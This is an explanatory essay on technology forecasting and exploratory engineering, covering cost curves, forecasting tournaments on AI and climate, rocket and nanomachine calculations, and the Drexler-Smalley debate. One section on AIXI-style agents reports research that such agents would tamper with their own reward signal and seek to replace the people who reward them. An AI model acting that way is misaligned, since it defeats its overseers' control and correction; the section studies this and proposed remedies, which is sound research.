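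In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas on nearly the same data. Farmer and Lafond describe Moore's law and Wright's law as roughly tied for first place. According to a summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the typical error (strictly, the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost) grew by about 2.5% for each further year ahead. Lafond and colleagues later found that Wright's law had only a slight advantage, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster learns little when the second law gives the same answer as the first.

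The selection of technologies makes this record look better than what a forecaster could expect in practice. Farmer and Lafond used whatever price records they could find, and a product that failed early is unlikely to have left a long one. They also excluded technologies that were not clearly improving. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013, solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper after inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity had generally doubled or tripled. In 1960 nobody had enough data to tell from cost trends which of the two would improve.

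### Solar power and the energy experts

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test in which researchers compared the actual costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from expert panels and from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

Curves therefore also produced the kind of pessimistic forecasts that energy experts are known for. A curve extends the average past rate of progress into the future, so it underestimates progress whenever the rate increases. Experts can in principle foresee an increase, perhaps because they know of a new factory or subsidy, but they also tend to share the same information, follow one another and have a stake in the outcome.

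Experts have also made the opposite mistake. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. A curve fitted to past costs would have done better, because it would at least have shown that costs were not falling.

Curves have a clearer advantage over expert judgment for estimating how wrong a forecast may be. Farmer and Lafond thought that individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with their own range for the cost of solar modules, although the two costs are not quite the same. A planner who relied on a narrow range would have been less prepared for the fall in costs that followed.

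### Forecasts of AI and climate technology since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute scored the forecasts for the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Forecasters expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual result.

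| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single result that forecasters gave a 9% chance would not show that they were wrong, because unlikely things do happen. Four such results in the same direction are harder to dismiss, but they are not independent, since one unexpectedly fast advance in language models would have raised all four.

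The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

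Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to its questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, reports that its combined forecasts on questions about AI did beat naive baselines. It rejects a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance, arguing that the claim depends on a small part of its record.

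Forecasts of AI still differ widely. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists in the 2022 tournament saw more danger from AI than superforecasters did, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's view. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave a 9% chance.

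*Introducing LEAP* reports early results from the institute's standing panel, in which experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed about how fast and how large those effects would be. The institute also corrected its account of one question, which asked participants to predict how others would judge the outcome. A percentage in these surveys can be either the chance of an event or a guess about other people's opinions, so it helps to check which one is meant.

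### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. In 2023 the leading language models often did no better than chance, but they have improved quickly. The ForecastBench test compares their accuracy with people's. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the median member of the public fell from second place on the test's leaderboard to 22nd in about a year, as AI systems overtook them. The best human forecasters were still ahead.

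The median superforecaster expects AI to overtake superforecasters on this test by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the years come from the institute's survey.

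Even if AI systems outperform the best human forecasters, this would not show that they can forecast technology decades ahead. Current systems are too new for anyone to have scored their ten-year forecasts. They could still help by producing many precise forecasts with little effort and updating them often, which would give later researchers a much better record to study.

### Which forecasts are reliable enough to use

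The National Research Council argues that a forecast can be successful without being accurate, partly because nobody can know in advance whether it will be accurate. But a planner can look at how accurate similar forecasts have been.

Technology forecasts are most reliable when they give a range for the cost of a product that has been getting cheaper for many years. In Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast, the two-standard-deviation band widens from a factor of about 2.6 either side of the median after five years to about 8 after 17. Yet over the same period, the chance that modules will cost more than at the start falls from about 14% to 5%, because the steady decline in cost outweighs the accumulated shocks. A government could therefore plan on modules being cheaper in 15 or 20 years, while remaining quite unsure of the price.

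The same model can estimate which of two things will happen first, which differential technological development depends on. Suppose a rival to solar costs a third as much and its price is not falling. If the cost of solar falls by 10% a year, solar has an even chance of being cheaper than the rival after about 11 years. The calculation requires price records for both technologies, and technologies that worry people because they are new usually have none.

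Forecasts that a particular kind of information technology will exist in 20 or 30 years have been accurate enough to guide research budgets. Forecasts about weapons, vehicles, materials and medicine have been much less accurate, and planners should treat them as possibilities to prepare for. The exact year a new capability will arrive is hard to predict even less than ten years ahead, and most forecasts that look further ahead get it wrong. For a danger such as a code-breaking quantum computer, planners should therefore use the early end of the range of forecast dates.

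Recent AI forecasts were too slow, which is a reason to prepare for capabilities to arrive earlier than the median forecast suggests. This does not prove that future forecasts will also be too slow, and the same forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate.

Forecasts of existential risk have the weakest support. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Accurate short-term forecasters were spread across the optimists and the pessimists, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose risk estimates to use.

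## How can a machine that nobody can build yet be analysed?

Cost curves need years of price records, and a machine that has never existed has none. Exploratory engineers start from physical law instead.

Drexler described the method in a 1991 essay, "Exploring Future Technologies", and in Appendix A of *Nanosystems* the following year, but people had used it before it had a name. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who pointed out in 1959 that known physics would allow someone to write a 24-volume encyclopaedia on the head of a pin. He calculated that the print would fit if reduced 25,000 times, and that each dot would still cover about 1,000 atoms, which is plenty for a readable mark.

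### The rules

The method comes down to five rules:

1. Pick a function and a level of performance, such as lifting a load into orbit, or holding a molecule in place to within a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre).
2. Use only well-tested physics. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler's appendix on this point. Drexler rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics. He also rejects any that needs a material stronger than those people already know or accepted physical models describe.
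3. Choose designs that are easy to analyse, even if they are slow or wasteful. A stiff part made of a diamond-like material is easier to model than a protein, which bends and folds in water.
4. Leave wide safety margins, so that the design still works if some of the estimates are wrong.
5. Claim only that future technology could do at least this well, and do not give a date.

Exploratory engineers can use simple designs and wide margins because their designs don't have to compete in a market. An aircraft company that made every part three times as strong as necessary would lose customers to companies with lighter planes, but someone who only wants to know whether a plane could fly can accept the extra weight. However, the design that is easiest to analyse may be very hard to build. For example, diamond machines are easier to analyse than proteins, but nobody knows how to build a diamond machine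 atom by atom, while living cells make proteins all the time.

The calculations should also err on the safe side. Jacob Rintamaki, who was planning experiments at Stanford to test Drexler's ideas, gives an example in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). To estimate how much a rod's position varies, Drexler uses an approximation that is always too high, but never by more than 1%.

Having several options increases an engineer's confidence. An engineer with several possible ways to make a part needs only one of them to work, whereas a scientist with several theories that fit the same data doesn't know which one is true. If five ways each have an even chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. Drexler therefore examines more than one strategy for building diamond structures. But options that depend on the same mistaken assumption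 will all fail. A machine that needs many unproven parts is also much less likely to work than any one of them. If ten parts each have an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 35%.

The claim is a lower bound because one sound design is enough to support it. Setting an upper bound requires ruling out every possible design, and usually only a law of nature can do that, as relativity does for faster-than-light travel.

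### Science, ordinary design and fiction

Exploratory engineers propose no new theories to test, and nobody can test the machine itself, so critics have to check the calculations. They can look for arithmetical mistakes, forces the designer neglected, or formulas used outside the conditions in which they hold.

Phoenix, an advocate of Drexler's work, concludes that scientists who cannot find a specific error should say "I don't know" instead of declaring the machine impossible. This is reasonable, but it leaves critics with most of the work of finding errors. A design with millions of parts can have faults that nobody notices until someone tries to build it, so the absence of known errors is much weaker evidence that the design would work than a working prototype.

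Phoenix also calls the method the only rigorous way for scientific results to reach engineers. Drexler was more modest about the method and thought that in an ideal world it would take only a tiny fraction of the effort people devote to theory, experiment or engineering.

Ordinary designers have to produce drawings that a workshop can follow, at a cost somebody will pay. In a post that Futurismic quotes, Drexler compares exploratory engineering to conceptual design, the first phase of this work, in which engineers settle the general form of a product. An exploratory engineer can leave out details, such as the type of fastening, if any of several known types would work.

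An exploratory engineer designing a spaceship has to state the fuel, the exhaust speed and the weight of the tanks, and must abandon the design if the calculations show that it would not work, while a novelist can give the ship whatever speed the plot needs. Arthur C. Clarke wrote science fiction, but he also did exploratory engineering when he proposed placing three satellites in fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Readers could check the orbit he proposed for themselves. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, puts his proposal about 19 years ahead of the technology.

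### Reaching orbit

The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Epoch AI notes that this was 41 years before any rocket reached space.

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. Each small amount of exhaust adds a little speed, and the gain is greater when the rocket is lighter. Adding up these gains until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

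Δv = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, u is the speed of the exhaust relative to the rocket, m₀ is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone. The equation follows from the conservation of momentum, so it meets the requirement for well-tested physics.

Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km/s. About 7.8 km/s of this is orbital speed, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the mass ratio m₀/m₁ must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. About 88% of the rocket's mass at lift-off has to be fuel and oxygen, which leaves 12% for the tanks, the engines and the load. This is hard, but no physical law forbids it. With an exhaust speed of 1 km/s, which is nearer to what gunpowder can provide, the mass ratio would have to be about 12,000.

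Building the rocket in stages makes the task much easier. Suppose that tanks and engines make up 12% of the mass of a fuelled stage. A single-stage rocket would fall just short of orbit even with no load. A two-stage rocket drops its first stage once the fuel is used up, so it doesn't have to carry those tanks and engines to orbit. If each stage provides half of the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only about 2.9, and the rocket can carry a load of about 6.5% of its lift-off mass into orbit. Even if tanks and engines made up 20% of each stage, the load would still be about 3%.

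An engineer in the early twentieth century could therefore have misjudged the weight of the tanks considerably and still reached the right conclusion. Drexler says in the same post that people could already estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably accurately, and that engineers who had studied the question were confident in multistage rockets.

The calculation leaves out how to cool the engine, pump the fuel fast enough and steer. Any of these could have been a serious obstacle, so an engineer would need to analyse each one before claiming that the whole vehicle was possible.

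### Thermal jitter in a molecular arm

Atoms at room temperature are always moving, so a molecular arm in one of Drexler's proposed machines might shake too much to hit its target. A chapter of *Nanosystems* deals with this problem for several kinds of part, including rods that stretch and bend. The simplest case treats the arm as a spring.

A spring of stiffness k, displaced by a distance x, stores energy of ½kx². According to classical statistical mechanics, the average of this energy is ½k_BT, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Setting the two equal gives the root-mean-square displacement, a measure of how far the tip typically strays:

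x_rms = √(k_BT / k)

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* also uses the classical formula for nanoscale parts. At 300 K, about room temperature, k_BT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the stiffness is 10 newtons per metre (N/m), the tip is typically displaced by about 0.02 nm, which is about 14% of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (about 0.15 nm).

Because the arm has to place many atoms, large errors must be rare even if the typical error is small. Suppose a placement fails whenever the tip is more than half a bond length to either side of its target. With a stiffness of 10 N/m, this would happen about once in 4,000 placements. The arm in *Nanosystems* contains about 4 million atoms, according to Rintamaki, so a machine that built a copy of it one atom at a time would make about 1,000 mistakes. A safety margin that doubled the stiffness to 20 N/m would reduce the failure rate to about one in five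 million, or fewer than one mistake per copy on average.

The standard formula for a bending beam gives some idea of whether an arm could be this stiff. A solid diamond rod 100 nm long and 30 nm thick, fixed at one end, would have a stiffness of about 120 N/m. Drexler's arm has roughly these dimensions but is less stiff because it needs joints and room for moving parts. Stiffness falls in proportion to size, so a rod one-tenth as large in every direction would have a stiffness of only 12 N/m. This is one reason not to make the arm as small as possible.

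Thermal motion therefore does not rule out a molecular arm that is stiff enough. But the calculation is far from showing that the arm would work. An atom in the right place might fail to bond, or might stick to the tool. This objection was central to Drexler's later dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley. The calculation also leaves out friction, heat and how to build the first arm.

Rintamaki accepts Drexler's mathematics on positional uncertainty but considers friction a much bigger problem, because researchers do not yet fully understand it at the nanoscale. He argues that Drexler failed to anticipate many forms of friction in his designs for mechanical computers made of sliding rods. He also warns against using the simple formula for every nanoscale machine, since it is based on an ideal spring and not all of them may behave like one.

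### Possibility claims and forecasts

A possibility claim is that at least one design consistent with known physics would perform a certain function. A forecast is that people will build such a machine by a certain date, usually with some probability. If nobody has built the machine by 2050, a forecast for 2050 was wrong, but the possibility claim may still be right. To refute the possibility claim, someone has to find an error in the design or the physics. Because a possibility claim has no deadline, it gains little support from lasting for decades.

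In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that physical law permits Drexler's advanced factories but argues that little can be inferred from this about how soon they will arrive. The physics is consistent with technology reaching the limits Drexler describes after a few more centuries at the current rate of progress, or after millennia at a tenth of that rate. Hanson criticises Drexler for expecting a sudden change without arguing for it.

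Hanson guessed, 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, that the world had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology and would need another one to three centuries to reach it. His estimate is no more reliable than other forecasts based on judgement, because there is no agreed way to measure progress towards full nanotechnology.

The last chapter of Drexler's *Nanosystems* works backwards from advanced factories to simpler machines that might lead to them, much as planners do in backcasting, and includes a section on development time. That time depends on funding, people and unexpected difficulties, so estimates of it cannot be as reliable as calculations of thermal jitter.

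Possibility claims are still useful to forecasters. A forecaster who accepts that a design is sound must give the machine some chance of existing one day. And a trend cannot justify forecasting a machine that would violate a physical law.

### Applying the method to AI agents

AI safety engineers can test a system or use formal methods to verify its behaviour, but both need a particular system to examine. Muehlhauser and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted to predict the behaviour of whole classes of future AI agents from their mathematical structure. Their article summarises proofs from other papers. It appeared as a Viewpoint in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, according to *New paper* (2014), an announcement by MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI.

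The agents they discuss are based on AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable way the world could work and gives simpler worlds more weight. Roughly, the weight halves for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a world. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' theorem as it makes observations, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number it receives from its environment.

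AIXI is uncomputable, which means no computer could run it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude it from exploratory engineering and use variants that need only finite computation. One approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed some classes of these agents and showed that several kinds would take control of their own reward signal. Suppose, for example, that an agent's only goal is to earn points. It can receive up to 1 point per step, and it earns 0.7 points per step by doing its task. It learns that it could spend ten steps tampering with the source of the points, earning nothing, and then receive 1 point at every step. Over 100 steps it would earn 70 points from the task and 90 by tampering. It will prefer to tamper if it plans more than about 33 steps ahead. Daniel Dewey reached the related conclusion that an agent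 that depends on people for its rewards will seek to replace those people with a more reliable mechanism.

Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid the problem if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and replaces its reward with a utility function, which measures how good an outcome is. This function must apply to the agent's internal model of the world. The agent would then gain nothing by faking a sensor reading, because the task would still be unfinished in its model. As another remedy, Dewey proposed agents that start without knowing what people want and learn it from evidence.

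It is doubtful whether this work counts as engineering. The rocket calculation uses the measured properties of fuel and metal, but an AIXI variant has no materials to measure. A finite computation can also be far too large for any physical computer. For example, an agent that had to examine every 300-bit program would face about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

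The reasoning also differs from Drexler's, because he needs only one working design and can leave a margin for error. A proof about AI agents covers every agent that meets its assumptions, but it may not hold for an agent that departs from them even slightly. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit that they are pushing the concept of exploratory engineering "a bit beyond" Drexler's definition, and that some experts do not expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI.

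The work is closer to theoretical computer science, which offers a good precedent. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of preventing a program from leaking the data it handles. Computer security researchers then worked on solutions. Proofs about idealised agents can likewise help researchers decide which faults to look for in real systems, though the proofs cannot show how likely those faults are.

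### Recent work and calls for more

People have since used similar methods to study brain emulation, the recording of neural activity and the precise positioning of molecules. Epoch AI wants more of this work because it thinks debates about AI have focused on how capable AI could become and neglected how difficult it would be to develop particular technologies. Ajeya Cotra, whom the essay quotes, expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Whether she is right depends partly on how much work and equipment those technologies require.

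Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely. They would then state their assumptions about the available AI workers, such as their number, speed, computing needs and access to physical equipment, and estimate how long development would take. By changing the assumptions, they could find out which ones affect the estimate most. The forecast would be conditional on having such AI workers, so someone would still have to estimate when they will exist.

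One of the essay's examples is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of probes that would land in another star system, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies onwards. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity would be able to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

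This would be far less demanding if probes could copy themselves. If one probe made ten copies and every copy did the same, the eleventh generation of copies would contain 100 billion probes, roughly one for each star in our galaxy. But the argument depends heavily on copying a complex machine from raw materials, which nobody has demonstrated. The margin for error is therefore harder to judge than it was for early rockets, because engineers could already test the metal that rockets would use.

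Epoch AI knows of only one public study that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, capacity would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. A small error in the doubling time would change that figure greatly, so the assumptions about labour and materials need careful checking.

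Epoch AI uses a lower-bound argument to answer some critics' objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would do. If a billion AI systems as good as top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion systems with greater abilities could too. The argument can't show that a technology is out of reach, because better systems might develop what expert-level systems could not. Epoch AI argues that finding that expert-level systems would fail would still help people identify which AI capabilities they disagree about.

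The essay cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as evidence that exploratory engineering can work, but Epoch AI acknowledges choosing these examples to support its case. The method might look much less successful if we could also see the failed attempts.

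## How well has exploratory engineering held up?

Supporters of exploratory engineering usually point to spaceflight as its great success. Early designers were right that rockets could reach orbit and the Moon. But some of the vehicles they designed would not have worked, and they badly underestimated how much money and time spaceflight would take.

### Spaceflight

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper has held up best. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and the upper stages of the Saturn V, the Apollo Moon rocket, did this in the 1960s. But he only sketched the vehicle, so his paper contained few details that could turn out to be wrong.

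The British Interplanetary Society (BIS), a club of space enthusiasts founded in Liverpool in 1933, produced a far more detailed design. According to Smithsonian magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket*, about a dozen members worked on a Moon ship from 1937 to 1939. They had little money, and British explosives law barred them from launching rockets, so a paper study suited them. They wanted to show that a ship of no more than 1,000 tons, burning known propellants, could take three people to the Moon for two weeks and bring them back.

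Informed critics had a serious argument against this, which the British Interplanetary Society's *The BIS Lunar Spaceship* explains. The trip required speed changes totalling more than 16 km/s, over four times the exhaust speed that anyone expected from the best propellants. A single-stage ship would have to be at least 99% propellant. Dividing it into stages would help, but even optimists thought each stage might have to weigh about ten times as much as the load it carried. With five stages, a one-tonne payload would need a ship of 100,000 tonnes, as large as an ocean liner.

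The factor of ten was too pessimistic. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon with three stages, which is a factor of about four per stage. The BIS instead designed a ship with more than 2,000 solid-fuel rocket tubes, which would drop away as they burned out so that the ship never carried much dead weight.

| | BIS design, 1939 | Apollo, 1969–1972 |
|---|---|---|
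| Lift-off mass | 1,000 tons | about 2,900 tonnes |
| Propulsion to leave Earth | solid-fuel tubes in five steps | 11 liquid-fuel engines in three stages |
| Crew | three, all landing | three, two of them landing |
| Time on the Moon | 14 days | up to about three days |
| Landing | the top section of the ship lands | a separate lander descends from lunar orbit |
| Return to Earth | air braking and parachute | air braking and parachute |

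io9's *The Union Jack on the Moon* calls the plan "uncannily similar" to Apollo. The British Interplanetary Society is harsher about its own work and accepts that the vehicle could never have performed as required. Arthur C. Clarke, who was on the committee, told Smithsonian magazine that the mistake was to choose solid fuel. The members had considered liquid fuel, but they calculated how much of it the engines would burn each second and could not imagine a pump that would cope. In Germany, Wernher von Braun's team was about to solve that problem.

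The members were therefore right that people could reach the Moon, but their design did not show it. Anyone who counts the 1939 study as a success for the method has to allow for this, because a claim that something is possible can be true even when the argument for it fails.

Some of their later work was much better. In 1947 Ralph Smith, an artist and self-taught engineer on the committee, accurately described the procedure that Apollo's lander would use. Darling, in *Ross, H(arry) E*, credits another member, Harry Ross, with proposing in 1949 that the crew leave their return fuel in lunar orbit, as Apollo's crews later did.

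Smith also proposed Megaroc, an enlarged German V-2 missile that would carry one person to about 300 km and back. The British government rejected the idea soon after he submitted it in December 1946. Long (2013) finds it remarkably similar to Mercury, the first American crewed spacecraft, including the hydrogen peroxide jets that controlled the cabin's orientation. Nobody tested Megaroc, but in 1961 Alan Shepard made the same kind of flight in a Mercury capsule. Smith had an advantage with Megaroc because the V-2's engine had already flown thousands of times, whereas the Moon ship depended on a vast array of motors that nobody had built.

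BIS members also used calculations to rule out the space gun in the film *Things to Come*. In 1937 one of them worked out that it would subject a 120-pound passenger to a force of 435 tons, thousands of times the passenger's weight.

Their forecasts were much less accurate than their physics. They predicted a launch within 15 years if someone gave them £200,000, then about a million dollars. The first landing came 30 years later, in a programme that cost about $25 billion. Even divided among Apollo's six landings, that was thousands of times their estimate.

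### Quantum algorithms

Shor's 1994 algorithm for breaking encryption also came before the hardware to run it. Mathematicians could check that it would work on an ideal quantum computer, but real quantum states are fragile. If each operation has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, a calculation with 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and one with a million operations almost never does. Some physicists therefore doubted that anyone could build a useful machine.

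In 1995, Shor proposed spreading the information in one qubit over several so that the machine could detect and correct errors. Other researchers then proved that if the error rate per operation is below a certain threshold, adding more qubits can make errors as rare as one likes. The case that such a machine was possible was therefore incomplete in 1994 but became much stronger over the next few years, even though nobody had built one.

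Experiments have since confirmed parts of the theory of quantum computing. In 2001 researchers at IBM and Stanford used seven qubits to factor 15. In 2024 Google reported that each time it enlarged the group of qubits protecting a piece of information, the error rate fell by about half, as the theory predicts for hardware with error rates below the threshold. Nobody has yet run Shor's algorithm on a number large enough to matter, so this case is a partial success.

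### Space colonies

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, asked his students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He came to think it was not, because lifting people and materials off a planet takes so much energy. He designed large enclosed settlements in space instead. McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, describes how O'Neill worked through their structure, energy supply, ecology and economics. In 1975 he and about thirty others studied the idea further at Stanford University and a nearby NASA centre.

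O'Neill estimated that the first space colony would cost about $30 billion, not much more than Apollo. McCray notes that the estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's cost projections. It failed because the space shuttle never came close to the cheap flights NASA had promised.

The claim that a colony is possible has not failed in the same way, because nobody has tried to build one. The structure is fairly easy to analyse with ordinary mechanics, but a closed ecology is much harder. In 1991, eight people began living in Biosphere 2, a sealed building in Arizona. Over 16 months, the oxygen level fell from about 21% to about 14%, and the operators had to pump in more. This shows that a closed system can go wrong in ways its designers did not calculate, though not that a closed colony is impossible.

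### What Drexler claimed about molecular manufacturing

Drexler's proposals for molecular manufacturing are the most ambitious and most disputed case. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagined assemblers, tiny devices that would position molecules precisely and could build copies of themselves. By the time he wrote *Nanosystems*, he pictured something closer to an ordinary factory. He summarised this later picture in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

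The factory would fit on a desk. Its smallest machines would push reactive molecules together at a chosen place and angle so that they bonded only there, a process Drexler calls mechanosynthesis. Larger machines would join the resulting parts into bigger ones, and conveyors would carry them along until the factory made finished products, including more factories.

Drexler expected this to be extremely productive because small things have shorter distances to move. If a one-metre arm completes one movement per second, an arm a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, completes a million. He argued that well-chosen reactions could run at about this rate and be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

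Chemists raised objections early. In *Critique of Nanotechnology* (Garfinkel, 1990), Robert Silby of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid machine parts, although they vibrate and bend. His colleague Rick Danheiser said that some of the structures Drexler had drawn could not exist. Garfinkel argued that a robot arm could pick up a single atom but would have difficulty releasing it. Drexler replied that assemblers would generally not handle single atoms, and admitted that his wording had sometimes suggested they would.

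### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage. The subtitle of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gives his view that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive.

*Re* (Finney, 2001), a mailing list post, quotes the core of Smalley's argument. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours. Smalley assumed that each of these atoms would need its own manipulator. But the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across, and the manipulators are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom would bond to the manipulator and often fail to come off in the right spot.

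Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, both work without them. When two molecules react, most of their atoms are held in place by existing bonds to their neighbours. This reply succeeds against the 2001 argument, which, if correct, would also rule out ribosomes.

In 2003 Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he now objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make anything that water would destroy. A machine that used them, he said, could not make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern industry. If the machine did not use water, he argued, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

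The claim that controlled synthesis needs water was too strong. In KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), Drexler replied that many enzymes work outside water, as the MIT chemist Alexander Klibanov had been showing since 1984. In a 2004 letter reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler added that he knew of no scientist willing to defend the claim.

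Smalley made a better argument in the final letter of the exchange. Drexler had written that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another product. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will cause some reaction, but usually not the one the builder wants, because the result depends on the combined motion of many atoms. He suspected that the list of conditions and products that would work reliably was "very, very short".

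Smalley did not rule out every useful set of reactions, and neither Drexler's calculations nor anyone's experiments had shown that any complete set could build a working factory.

### Physical law, the path and the date

The argument between Drexler and Smalley combined three disputes: whether assemblers are possible, whether anyone has demonstrated one, and when they might arrive. Freitas and Merkle (2004), who support molecular manufacturing, listed impossibility and lack of demonstration as separate objections in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

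Drexler's proposals have held up fairly well against physical law. The physicist Richard Jones, an informed critic, found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* that would invalidate it. He writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that the proposals do not obviously break physical laws. But he thinks their supporters seriously underestimate two features of the nanoscale, the strong forces between surfaces and the constant random jostling of molecules. These would matter most for machines at room temperature in ordinary air. He also says that the book treats many vital components as "black boxes", describing what they do without fully working out how they would do it.

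The lack of a path to building such machines is a bigger weakness. Supporters disagreed about how to start. Drexler preferred to begin with soft, protein-like machines in liquid and use them to build stiffer ones, while Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle wanted to go straight to building diamond with a probe. Jones saw no clear way from soft machines to hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who moves atoms with such probes, wrote in the comments that nobody had demonstrated even one step of mechanosynthesis as *Nanosystems* describes it. Drexler answered that uncoordinated research projects would never produce a factory, and that building one needed a deliberate engineering programme.

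Forecasts of when molecular manufacturing would arrive have done worst. In the mid-2000s the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, thought a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. Jones called this highly implausible, and about twenty years later nobody has built one. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil expected useful molecular assembly by the 2020s. In the preface to *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013), Dennis Pamlin expected the transformation in less than a generation.

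### The 2006 review

Drexler asked for an independent scientific review in both of his 2003 letters. He got something close to one in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme.

Congress had asked only whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure, was feasible for manufacturing. The committee answered that it was feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. Complex products are harder because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each part has a 0.1% chance of joining wrongly, about 90% of products with 100 parts will have no errors, but only about one in 22,000 products with 10,000 parts will have none.

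The committee then considered the broader question of factories that build complex systems with molecular precision. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science. But many of the key ideas had no experimental support, and someone can show that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it.

The committee concluded that the reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said that the quality and complexity of their products, "while they can be calculated in theory, cannot be predicted with confidence", and that the best route for research could not be reliably predicted either. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

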